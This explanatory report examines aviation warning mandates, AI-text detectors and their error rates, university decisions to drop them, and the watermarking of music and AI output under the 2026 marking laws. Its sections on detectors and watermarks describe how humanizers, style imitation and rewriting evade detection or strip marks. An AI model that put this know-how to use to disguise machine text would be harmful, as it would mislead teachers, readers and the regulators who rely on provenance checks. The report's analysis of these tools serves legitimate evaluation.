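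A mandate that stays in force can keep early failures from permanently discrediting a safety tool, because people who distrust the tool still have to use the repaired version. Airline pilots used the corrected warning system on their next flight whatever they thought of the old one, whereas a car owner who had disconnected a seat-belt interlock would never learn that a later one worked better. The mandate also preserved the market for manufacturers of the warning systems, while American production of truck antilock brakes collapsed after a court struck down the rule requiring them.

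The mandate probably survived partly because the FAA relaxed it at the right moment. The agency let airlines switch the units off but still made them install the equipment, which spared pilots months of false alarms without ending the demand for a repair. NHTSA's truck rule offered no similarly safe way to turn off the antilock units, because a truck without working units still had its powerful new brakes.

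Airlines had not asked the FAA to drop its requirement for ground proximity warning systems, and some had installed them before the requirement existed, so the systems might have survived without the mandate. Mandates also did some harm. The outdated minimum standard for ground proximity warnings let airlines keep early units like the one in the Azores crash, and the legal deadline for TCAS discouraged the FAA from testing further when unnecessary alerts appeared in trials.

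The committee relied on complaints and data from the airlines when it revised the standard. The national reporting system's first incident reports date from July 1976, two months after that revision, so they played a limited part in the early recovery. Reports and questionnaires were more useful later, especially for TCAS, where they showed which alerts were unnecessary and why.

Having a small number of expert users clearly helped. Pilots could describe a fault precisely, and their employers and unions could take it directly to the regulator. Pilots' own lives were also at stake, and in daylight they could often dismiss a false alarm by looking out of the window. But their expertise did not stop some of them from losing patience and switching the systems off without authorisation, and in one laboratory study early errors did more lasting damage to the trust of experts than of novices.

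The power to update every unit mattered only when the FAA used it. Better TCAS software reached the whole fleet about four years after the first installations. With ground proximity warnings, the FAA acted within a year on the false alarms, which annoyed pilots every week. But it waited until 2000 to require a system that fixed the late warnings, which mattered only in rare emergencies.

Crashes also kept attention on the need for the alarms, though deaths alone are not enough to keep a safeguard in place. When Congress banned the interlock requirement, far more Americans were dying unbelted in cars than in airliner crashes. But an airliner crash kills many people at once, and public investigators then report whether an alarm sounded and how the crew responded. After the Pensacola and Azores crashes, the NTSB asked for better alarms to address the failings of the existing ones.

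## Detectors of AI-written text

A teacher can't quickly check whether a detector is right to label an essay as AI-written, and if the label is wrong, the student suffers. No law required schools to keep using detectors while engineers improved them, as one did for cockpit alarms. Universities could switch detectors off at any time, and a growing number have done so since 2023, some after newer detectors had done well in independent tests. Many schoolteachers have kept using detectors, and some websites have started to.

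### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. The language models behind chatbots write by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so their writing tends to look predictable to other language models. The standard measure is perplexity. If a text has *N* words, and a model gives each word a probability *p* in light of the words before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*].

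If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the writer were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. GPTZero, one of the first commercial detectors, also measures "burstiness", or how much the level of surprise varies across the text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

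*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) lists some refinements of this approach. DetectGPT measures how small changes to a text's wording affect its probability, which nearly always falls for machine writing but can rise or fall for human writing. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under a second model. This helps with unusual subjects, which can make even machine writing look unpredictable.

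The other kind of detector is a trained classifier. Developers give a neural network many examples of human and AI writing, and it learns to tell them apart without anyone specifying what to look for. It can also learn differences that have nothing to do with who wrote the text. Researchers found that line breaks alone were enough to separate the human examples from the machine ones in several collections of scientific text. Pangram, a newer commercial detector, is a classifier that does not use perplexity. Its makers report that they repeatedly search for human texts it wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

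Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a text. Neither can give a student evidence to examine, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied source. A watermark would be better evidence, but only if the AI company had put one in the text.

### The first tools

OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. The company reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Suppose a university had used it on 1,000 essays, of which AI had written 200. It would have flagged 52 of the 200 AI-written essays and 72 of the 800 others, so nearly three in five flagged essays would have been written by students without AI. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to SUNY's *Student Evaluation Practices and Assessment Strategies*.

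The best-known evidence against detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written. The same detectors correctly classified almost all of the 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

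The essays came from different tasks and age groups, so this comparison alone does not prove that the writers' command of English caused the errors. A further experiment makes that explanation much more likely. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. People writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity.

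The seven detectors also tended to fail on the same essays. All seven flagged 18 of the 91, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025). If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged only about three of the same essays. A school that responded in 2023 by distrusting every detector of this kind therefore made a fair judgement, because another brand would probably have flagged many of the same students' work.

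These detectors were also easy to evade. After the researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college application essays in literary language, the highest detection rate among the seven tools fell from 100% to 13%.

In at least one false accusation from this period, a Texas A&M professor used ChatGPT instead of a detector. The professor pasted students' essays into it to find out whether they had cheated and gave the class incomplete grades. ChatGPT is not designed to recognise its own writing, but people who read about the case could easily have taken it as a failure of AI detection in general.

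### Vanderbilt's estimate

Many universities got an AI detector through Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker they already used. When Turnitin launched the detector in 2023, it put the false positive rate at about 1%, but in June of that year it acknowledged that the true rate was higher. Vanderbilt University disabled the tool in August. Vanderbilt had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a 1% rate could have meant around 750 were falsely labeled as AI-written, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026).

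The calculation is reasonable, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and students must have written nearly all of those papers themselves. However, it was a projection from Turnitin's own figure. Turnitin's AI detector did not exist in 2022, and Vanderbilt did not find 750 wrongly accused students.

### Newer detectors in independent tests

The most thorough test of newer detectors is by Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. They had four AI models each write a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. They then ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and an older open-source one called RoBERTa.

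The table applies their error rates to the same 1,000 essays as before, using a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the four AI models.

| Detector | AI essays caught, out of 200 | Human essays wrongly flagged, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 52 | 72 |
| RoBERTa | 196 to 199 | 760 |
| Originality.ai | 125 to 195 | 1 |
| GPTZero | 194 to 199 | 6 |
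| Pangram | 195 to 197 | 0 |

The commercial tools were far better than OpenAI's early classifier, but the open-source detector was useless at this threshold because it flagged almost everything as AI-written. A teacher who picked a free detector online in 2025 could still have gotten results as bad as any in 2023.

Originality.ai caught the fewest AI texts because it missed 37% of the passages by one model, Claude Opus 4. It missed 5% or less when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and type of text. But they chose those thresholds on the same passages they used to score the detectors, so customers should expect somewhat worse results.

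A threshold of 0.5 does not mean the same thing on every detector, which makes products hard to compare. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. In symbols, it chooses the threshold *t* that gives the lowest

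false negative rate(*t*), subject to false positive rate(*t*) ≤ cap.

A 0.5% cap on false positives would allow at most four of the 800 human essays to be wrongly flagged as AI-written. Pangram met this cap with almost no loss of detection, while GPTZero and Originality.ai needed a looser cap of about 1% to do well. The strictest cap in the study was 0.01%, but 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm such a low rate, since a single error would be about 0.05%.

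Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 and got similar results. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages that 99 well-known writers had published before 2022, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a simple prompt.

These tests used professional writing, reviews and résumés, so they do not show whether the newer detectors still misjudge students who write in a second language. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports a smaller check that used student work. Joseph Reagle, a teacher, ran Pangram on 278 responses that his students had written before ChatGPT came out, and it flagged none of them. In a sample of 50 from autumn 2025, it labelled 42% as fully or partly AI-written.

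### Edited and disguised text

Detectors do much worse when a person and an AI have both worked on a text, or when someone has tried to hide the AI's part. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 and from 2023 to 2025. They had the AI model Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract and also write a new one from the body of the paper. They then ran all versions through the detectors Pangram and GPTZero, before and after rewriting them with a "humanizer", a program that alters AI text to evade detectors.

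| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Abstracts polished by AI | 64% to 80% | 38% to 49% |
| New abstracts by AI | 97% | 84% to 85% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 2% to 3% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who honestly uses AI for editing runs a greater risk of punishment than one who cheats and then uses a humanizer. The results for polished abstracts need careful interpretation, however, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A detector that flags such a text correctly detects AI wording, even if the author's university permits that kind of help.

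It is also unclear how many of the flags on recent originals were wrong. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. Real AI use probably accounts for many of the recent flags, rather than errors on the prose of some fields, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts.

Even an accurate detector could flag many students who used AI only for permitted editing. Suppose that, in a class of 1,000 students, 120 submit AI-written work and 100 others have AI polish their own essays, as the rules allow. If Pangram performed as it did on the abstracts, it would catch about 117 of the first group and flag 64 to 80 of the second. More than a third of the flagged students would have broken no rule. The figure of 120 is based on a 2026 survey of British undergraduates, cited in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), in which 94% had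 used generative AI for assessed work but only 12% had put its text straight into a submission.

Studies conflict on how well detectors catch AI text that has been run through a humanizer, a program that disguises it. Jabarian and Imas used a humanizer called StealthGPT, and Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and a later version of Pangram missed at least 96% of the disguised abstracts. A detector's success against one humanizer is therefore little evidence that it will succeed against another. Jabarian and Imas expected an arms race and recommended regular public audits.

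Students may be able to evade detectors without special software by asking a model to imitate their old essays. Epoch AI tested a similar method by showing three leading models five passages by an author and asking for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

A text detector that engineers have made reliable can become unreliable again because people are trying to defeat it, which does not happen with a truck's brakes. The University of Kentucky warns that detectors' accuracy can change with each release of an AI model, often in much less than a semester.

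### Universities that switched detectors off

According to Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), the trade publication Inside Higher Ed reported in August 2026 that at least a dozen universities had disabled Turnitin's AI detector and several had banned such tools. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) described the same trend in October.

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 and explained its decision in unusual detail. The vice provost, Davis (2026), announced the cancellation to instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. The detector had checked 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024, and Davis calculated that a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,485 wrong flags. This is slightly too high even at that rate, because AI had presumably written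 some of the work, and flagging that work would be correct. If AI had written a fifth, the figure would be about 1,190.

Davis also reported that 33% of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result. The university already prohibited instructors from relying on a detector alone, so the boards could not uphold such a case even if the detector had correctly flagged the student's work.

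Some instructors objected to the cancellation. They had used the detector as a prompt to compare an essay with a student's earlier work, according to *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a faculty forum post. They complained that the university was mostly citing a misuse it had already banned. The forum reply attributed the decision's mid-semester timing to the subscription's renewal date.

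Universities elsewhere have given various reasons. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, asked nine South African universities about their policies. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) and a notice from Capilano University (2026) explain two Canadian decisions. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) covers a British one.

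| University | Decision | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Waterloo, Canada | Stopped using Turnitin's AI detector, September 2025 | Unreliability, bias against second-language writers |
| Cape Town, South Africa | Disabled its detector, October 2025 | Unreliability, shift towards redesigning assessments |
| Stellenbosch, South Africa | Stopped using Turnitin's AI detector, end of 2025 | Unreliability, "enforcement illusion" |
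| Capilano, Canada | Ended its whole Turnitin licence, April 2026 | Budget, privacy, equity, doubts about how well Turnitin works |
| Free State, South Africa | Stopped using AI detection software, July 2026 | Inaccuracy, severe effects of a false allegation |
| Southampton, UK | Will not renew Turnitin after 2026–27 | Possible use of students' work to train AI |

A simple count of cancellations can mislead, as the last column shows. Southampton complained about contract terms, an accusation Turnitin denies. Capilano had never enabled the AI detector. Both universities also gave up the plagiarism checker, so neither decision is good evidence of lost trust in AI detection.

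Two universities also drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same error rate. Washington State University considered 1% too high. South Africa's North-West University told Mashabane that a rate below 1% made its detector a useful first indicator, although lecturers had to verify each case. A detector's accuracy figure doesn't show how many students will be affected, because that also depends on how many essays a university checks and what it does after a flag.

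### Where detectors are still in use

The cancellations involve a small share of the market. Undark (2025) reported that more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students licensed Turnitin's software, though not all used its AI detector. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (July 2026) faulted British universities for not following universities abroad that had dropped AI detection. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that many institutions still treat detector scores as evidence, and that some have set a score above which a student may face discipline.

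Detectors are also common in American schools. In a 2025 survey of public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, 43% said they used AI detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them (Fortune, 2026). Many of these teachers may not have heard of Vanderbilt's decision or the TOEFL study. They may also face lower stakes, since a teacher can respond to a flag by talking to the student, while a university may have to hold a formal hearing.

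Detectors seem to be gaining influence in publishing. The newsletter website Substack has made a deal with the detector company Pangram that lets readers check whether AI wrote a post, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Requarth notes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Pangram flagged *Shy Girl*, a novel that the publisher Hachette cancelled, and a Modern Love column that was spreading on social media. Requarth also criticises a University of Maryland paper in which researchers, four of them Pangram employees, used the detector on 250,000 newspaper articles and concluded that about 9% contained AI-generated text.

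A detector can be good enough for a survey of this kind and still be risky as proof against an individual writer. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human article in a thousand, only about 230 of the 22,500 flags (nine per cent of 250,000 articles) would be false, which would barely change the overall estimate. But each false flag could damage a writer's reputation, and nobody could tell from the scores which flags were false.

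### How much of the retreat is spillover?

Some of the case against today's detectors rests on the failures of older ones. Do's article of August 2026 opens with the finding that seven "widely used detectors" wrongly flagged 61% of essays by non-native speakers. Goldbach repeated the figure that November in a Newsweek article, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), and called the evidence of failure "now substantial". Neither writer mentions that the test took place in 2023, so a reader would probably assume that it covered products on sale in 2026.

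The TOEFL study did not cover Turnitin's detector, the one most of these universities were switching off. The study's explanation for the errors, low perplexity, also does not apply directly to Pangram. Do acknowledges contrary evidence, including a study of 160 genuine student assignments with no false positives. But people who see all detectors as one product are likely to remember the 61% figure, as the experiments on algorithmic transference would suggest.

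Universities have relied on old evidence too. Waterloo's September 2025 notice cites studies from 2023 and 2024 to support its claim that detectors are unreliable. That same month, Jabarian and Imas described one of these studies, by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, as out of date and focused on tools with "antiquated techniques". Washington State's memo comes closest to showing spillover in a single decision. Davis's estimate of false flags concerns only Turnitin, but the university declined to endorse any AI detector.

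Newer detectors might have greatly reduced the number of false flags. Finding no errors in a test does not prove that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If a detector makes no errors on *n* human texts, the highest rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3/*n*. The table applies this to Pangram and to the number of assignments that Washington State checked in one semester:

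| Test | Human texts, none flagged | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong flags at that rate in 148,547 assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0.15% | About 220 |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0.6% | About 900 |
| Karr and colleagues, older abstracts | 306 | 1.0% | About 1,460 |
| Reagle, student responses | 278 | 1.1% | About 1,600 |
| All four together | 3,071 | 0.1% | About 150 |

If these results carried over to student essays, Pangram would produce at most about a tenth as many false flags as Davis estimated for Turnitin. That is a large assumption, because only Reagle's texts came from students and his sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1%. A cautious administrator who knew all of this research could therefore still doubt that the fault had been fixed, especially for second-language writers.

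Universities also have objections that a lower error rate would not remove. A committee at Boise State University found too little value in detectors to justify adopting them and raised concerns about due process, according to *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026). Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism checkers, points out that a detector can't explain why it flagged a text, so a university may lose in court if it relies on the score. Davis warned that sending students' work to an outside company could violate their privacy and intellectual property rights.

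The rules on cheating have also become less clear. Palmer (2026) reports in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* that academics have not agreed on which uses of AI in writing are acceptable. In 2023 a university could treat almost any AI text in an essay as misconduct. Where it now permits some AI help, a correct flag is no longer enough to show that the student did anything wrong. Some universities have probably lost interest in detectors for this reason, even if they think the software has improved.

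The timing may also reflect the fact that universities often copy one another's policies. Davis's first argument was that the cancellation brought Washington State into line with other research universities, and he named six. A decision that one university made in 2023 because of a weak detector can therefore influence another in 2026 without anyone at the second university looking at the evidence again. This would be spillover even if the staff involved had no strong opinion about detectors.

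Not every university that rejects detectors has ruled them out permanently. The University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg has never used them, and its director of academic affairs told Mashabane that they "should never have been used", but the university would reconsider if sufficiently accurate tools became available. This is consistent with judging the tools on their merits, provided that someone at the university checks whether they have improved.

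Spillover probably explains only a small part of the retreat from detectors. The 2023 failures gave universities a memorable statistic and made it easier to reject every detector at once. But most universities that switched off a detector were rejecting Turnitin's, which they had sensible reasons to doubt. If distrust had spread strongly to all detectors, teachers, Substack and the many universities that still use them would probably be less enthusiastic.

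A university could test a newer detector on its own students' old essays fairly easily, because any essay from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human-written. Reagle paid about $30 to check 578 short responses, or about 5 cents each, and Jabarian and Imas paid about 2 cents a passage on average. At those prices, checking 10,000 essays would cost roughly $200 to $500, and the university could compare the results for native and non-native writers. It would need to settle the privacy question first, and the trial would not show how many disguised AI-written essays the detector missed. Davis's memo cites no trial of this kind, and Vanderbilt's estimate multiplied the error rate Turnitin reported by the number of papers.

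## Watermarks in music and in AI output

A watermark gives a detector a hidden signal to look for, so the detector does not have to judge authorship from the writing itself. In an early public failure, researchers in 2000 defeated four watermarks that the music industry was considering for protecting songs. Others have since found ways to remove watermarks from AI output. Even so, EU law has required AI companies to mark their systems' output since August 2026, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted text watermarks.

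### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

In late 1998 the recording industry joined with electronics and internet companies to form the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) in response to the spread of MP3 files. It eventually had more than 200 members. One of its plans was to hide a watermark in each recording. Players and recorders would check for the mark and block playback or copying of a song if the rules attached to it forbade that.

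On September 6, 2000, SDMI's executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, published an open letter inviting hackers to break the technologies its members had proposed. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001), the challenge covered four watermarks and two other security technologies. Participants received no documentation and could not examine the software. For each watermark, they had marked and unmarked versions of one song, and only a marked version of a second. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound.

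Craver's team, which included the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, defeated all four watermarks. So did a second team, as Webster (2001) reported on *JulienStern.org*. Felten told reporters that watermarks "can work in some applications, but not in this kind of public scheme", according to InternetNews' *Princeton Team Cracks SDMI*. He objected that every player would need a detector, which would make a pirate's job much easier. A pirate could use any player to check whether an attack had worked, and then share the clean copy with everyone else.

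The team had given up any claim to prize money so that it could publish. On April 9, 2001, SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, warned the researchers that disclosing their findings could expose them to action under US copyright law, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. In a statement also headed *Reading Between the Lines*, Felten (2001) told a workshop in Pittsburgh on April 26 that the team was withdrawing its paper. The paper came out that August at a security conference. By then SDMI had suspended its work because its members could not agree on any of the proposed technologies, and it never resumed that work.

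SDMI might have collapsed even if no one had defeated its watermarks. Its members had competing interests, and people already owned MP3 players that would have ignored any watermark.

Record companies then relied on encryption and copy-protection software. Apple's music store, which opened in 2003, sold encrypted songs. Sony BMG put copy-protection programs on about 22 million CDs, and in 2005 researchers revealed that these programs altered customers' operating systems and left them open to attack. By 2009 Apple was selling songs from all the major record companies without copy protection.

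The failure of 2000 ended one plan for watermarking music but did not discredit watermarks in general, even among the companies that had paid for the plan. Sony Music and Universal Music helped design a system for the watermarking company Activated Content, and studios and labels use hidden marks to prove ownership or trace leaked copies. The film industry kept a scheme much like SDMI's. Its audio watermark, Cinavia, was in development from 1999, and every consumer Blu-ray player eventually had to include a detector for it.

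### How a text watermark works

Most research on text watermarks builds on the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023). Before the model picks each word, a program feeds the preceding word or words and a secret key into a random number generator. The generator sorts the model's vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, and the program slightly raises the scores of the favoured ones. The model then chooses as usual. The sorting changes at every position, so no word is favoured throughout the text and a reader has no pattern to notice.

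Anyone with the key can repeat the sorting at each position and count how many of the words were favoured. This does not require access to the model. If a text has *T* words, a share *γ* of the vocabulary is favoured each time, and the detector finds *s* favoured words, then the strength of the evidence is

*z* = (*s* − *γT*) / √[*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*],

as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. The top line is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of chance variation.

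Suppose a text has 200 words and the program favours half the vocabulary for each word. Someone writing without the key would use about 100 favoured words. If the detector finds 140, then *z* = (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7. An unmarked text has roughly a one in 130 million chance of scoring this high.

The evidence gets stronger with length and weaker when the model has little choice of words. If a sentence names Newton's most famous work and has reached "Principia", only "Mathematica" will do, and the watermark cannot change it. The table shows *z* for a text in which 70% of words are favoured and for one in which the subject leaves so little choice that only 55% are:

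| Length | *z* if 70% of words are favoured | *z* if 55% are favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 200 words | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 800 words | 11.3 | 2.8 |

For a 1% false positive rate, a detector needs a *z* threshold of about 2.3. At that threshold, it would catch the first kind of text at 50 words but usually miss the second at 200 words.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, works differently. The model draws several candidate words from its own predictions, and the key and the preceding words decide which candidate wins a series of knockout rounds, so the watermark can only select words the model might have chosen anyway. Anthropic uses a version of this method for its model Claude. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as varied as before, but someone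 who knows the digits can later recognise the game. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed the first watermark of this family in 2022.

### Why researchers called watermarks breakable

Rewriting a watermarked text weakens the watermark, because the new words are chosen without the key. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can tell whether an altered text is still good and can make small changes that usually keep it good. The proof also covers images. It does not show that removal takes little effort or that many people will attempt it, and much of the disagreement about watermarks is about these two questions.

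A mark that survives editing has a different weakness. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, points out that someone can change what a marked text says while leaving the mark in place. A forger could make a polite answer abusive, and the mark would still attribute it to the AI company. Nobody can forge signed metadata, a note attached to a file and sealed with the company's cryptographic signature, but almost anyone can remove it. Puccetti concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each of the EU's requirements separately, but that no single method meets them all.

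Many companies mark AI-generated images with both metadata and a watermark. The common metadata standard, C2PA, records which program made or edited a file. This metadata can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file, according to OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive. OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to its images from 2024 and added Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026.

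### OpenAI held its text watermark back

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it released one. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) cites an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the company had debated the watermark for about two years and could have released it a year earlier. The watermark was reportedly 99.9% effective, but that figure is hard to interpret because it does not distinguish marked texts that the detector missed from unmarked texts that it flagged.

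The company's surveys gave it reasons to release the watermark and to withhold it. In April 2023, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Willison (2024). But nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said the technology would put them off, according to OODA Loop. Both results make sense if people want others' AI use to be detectable but not their own.

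OpenAI gave different reasons in public. Its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) says that the watermark held up well against local changes, but that bad actors could easily circumvent it by thoroughly rewriting the text. The company also expected that even an accurate detector would produce many false positives if applied to enough text. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

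The worry about non-native speakers differs from the bias of the 2023 text detectors, which wrongly flagged essays that second-language writers had written themselves. A watermark would mostly be correct when it flagged these writers' text as AI-generated. The harm would come from readers who think less of anyone who used AI, and better accuracy would not prevent it. OpenAI did not mention the classifier it had withdrawn in 2023 in its statement, and the loss of customers and the ease of removing the watermark are enough to explain the delay without the classifier's failure.

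Google, by contrast, watermarked some of the answers its chatbot Gemini gave to the public and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across about 20 million responses, the ratings of marked and unmarked answers did not differ significantly. In October 2024, Google released the method for other developers to use, as Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced.

Google tested the quality of its answers in a large field trial, but users did not know which answers were watermarked. So the trial could not show whether people would leave a service that openly watermarked their text, which was the question in OpenAI's survey. It also did not measure how reliably a detector works after people have edited the text and passed it on.

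In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions, but gives no number. Some feared that readers would assume the AI had done all the work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press release might be marked as AI output even if the press office had used Claude only to tidy or translate it. Anthropic replied that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own word choices for the mark to be detected, but confirmed that translations carry it.

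Other critics objected on principle to letting anything except good writing influence a tool's choice of words. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) called it unacceptable to sacrifice even "an iota" of clarity or quality for a hidden signal. Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. These disputes concern reputation and style, and people would have raised the same objections to a watermark that nobody could remove.

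### Marking laws in 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. It applied to new systems from August 2, 2026, but a separate regulation gave companies until December 2 for systems already on the market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

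In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by August. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The code's second draft stated that "No single active marking technique suffices", according to a newsletter by mvidmar, and called for combining metadata, watermarks and companies' records of what their systems have produced.

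China and California have also passed marking laws, with different coverage:

| | Start date | Covers text? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for older systems | Yes | Marks that machines can read |
| China | September 1, 2025 | Yes | Visible labels in many cases, and hidden labels in file metadata |
| California | August 2, 2026 | No | Hidden marks in images, audio and video, an optional visible label and a free detection tool |

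China's rules require platforms to check uploads for hidden labels but only encourage watermarks. California's law applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It was due to start in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment postponed it and added duties for large online platforms from 2027.

The EU rule ended OpenAI's long delay. In October 2026 the company announced textGrain, a new text watermark that it planned to apply to eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Outside the EU, only business customers who ask for the watermark will get it. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way yet to limit the mark to one region.

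A legal requirement also eases OpenAI's earlier commercial problem, because customers who dislike watermarks have less reason to leave ChatGPT if the main alternatives have to use them too. This advantage is weaker outside the EU, which may be why OpenAI did not make the watermark its global default.

OpenAI's tests show that its watermark falls short of the ideal in the worked example. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

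Even when the text is unedited, most of the detector's flags can be wrong if few of the passages checked come from OpenAI's models. Among 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which OpenAI's models wrote 100, the detector would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag 99. OpenAI cited the risk of false positives and missed watermarks when it limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations.

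### Who can check the marks

The public cannot use OpenAI's text detector, so ordinary readers learn nothing from the watermark. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". Images are easier to check because OpenAI has a public web page for verifying them, but people scrolling through a feed are unlikely to upload each picture. Most readers therefore depend on platforms to detect the marks and show a label.

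Audits suggest that platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media services. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, in its description. The publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms that year and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. These tests show that a mark can fail to inform viewers even when nobody has tried to remove it. Both tests predate the start of the EU and California rules, so compliance may have improved.

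Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a company is marking its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do this for Claude without the key. In the published test he started with, a model copies a sentence containing a number and then chooses one of four words. Because a watermark's effect depends on the preceding words, changing the number should shift the choice in a consistent way. The test worked on a small open model that he had watermarked himself. He then ran ten versions of it on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, and none detected a watermark.

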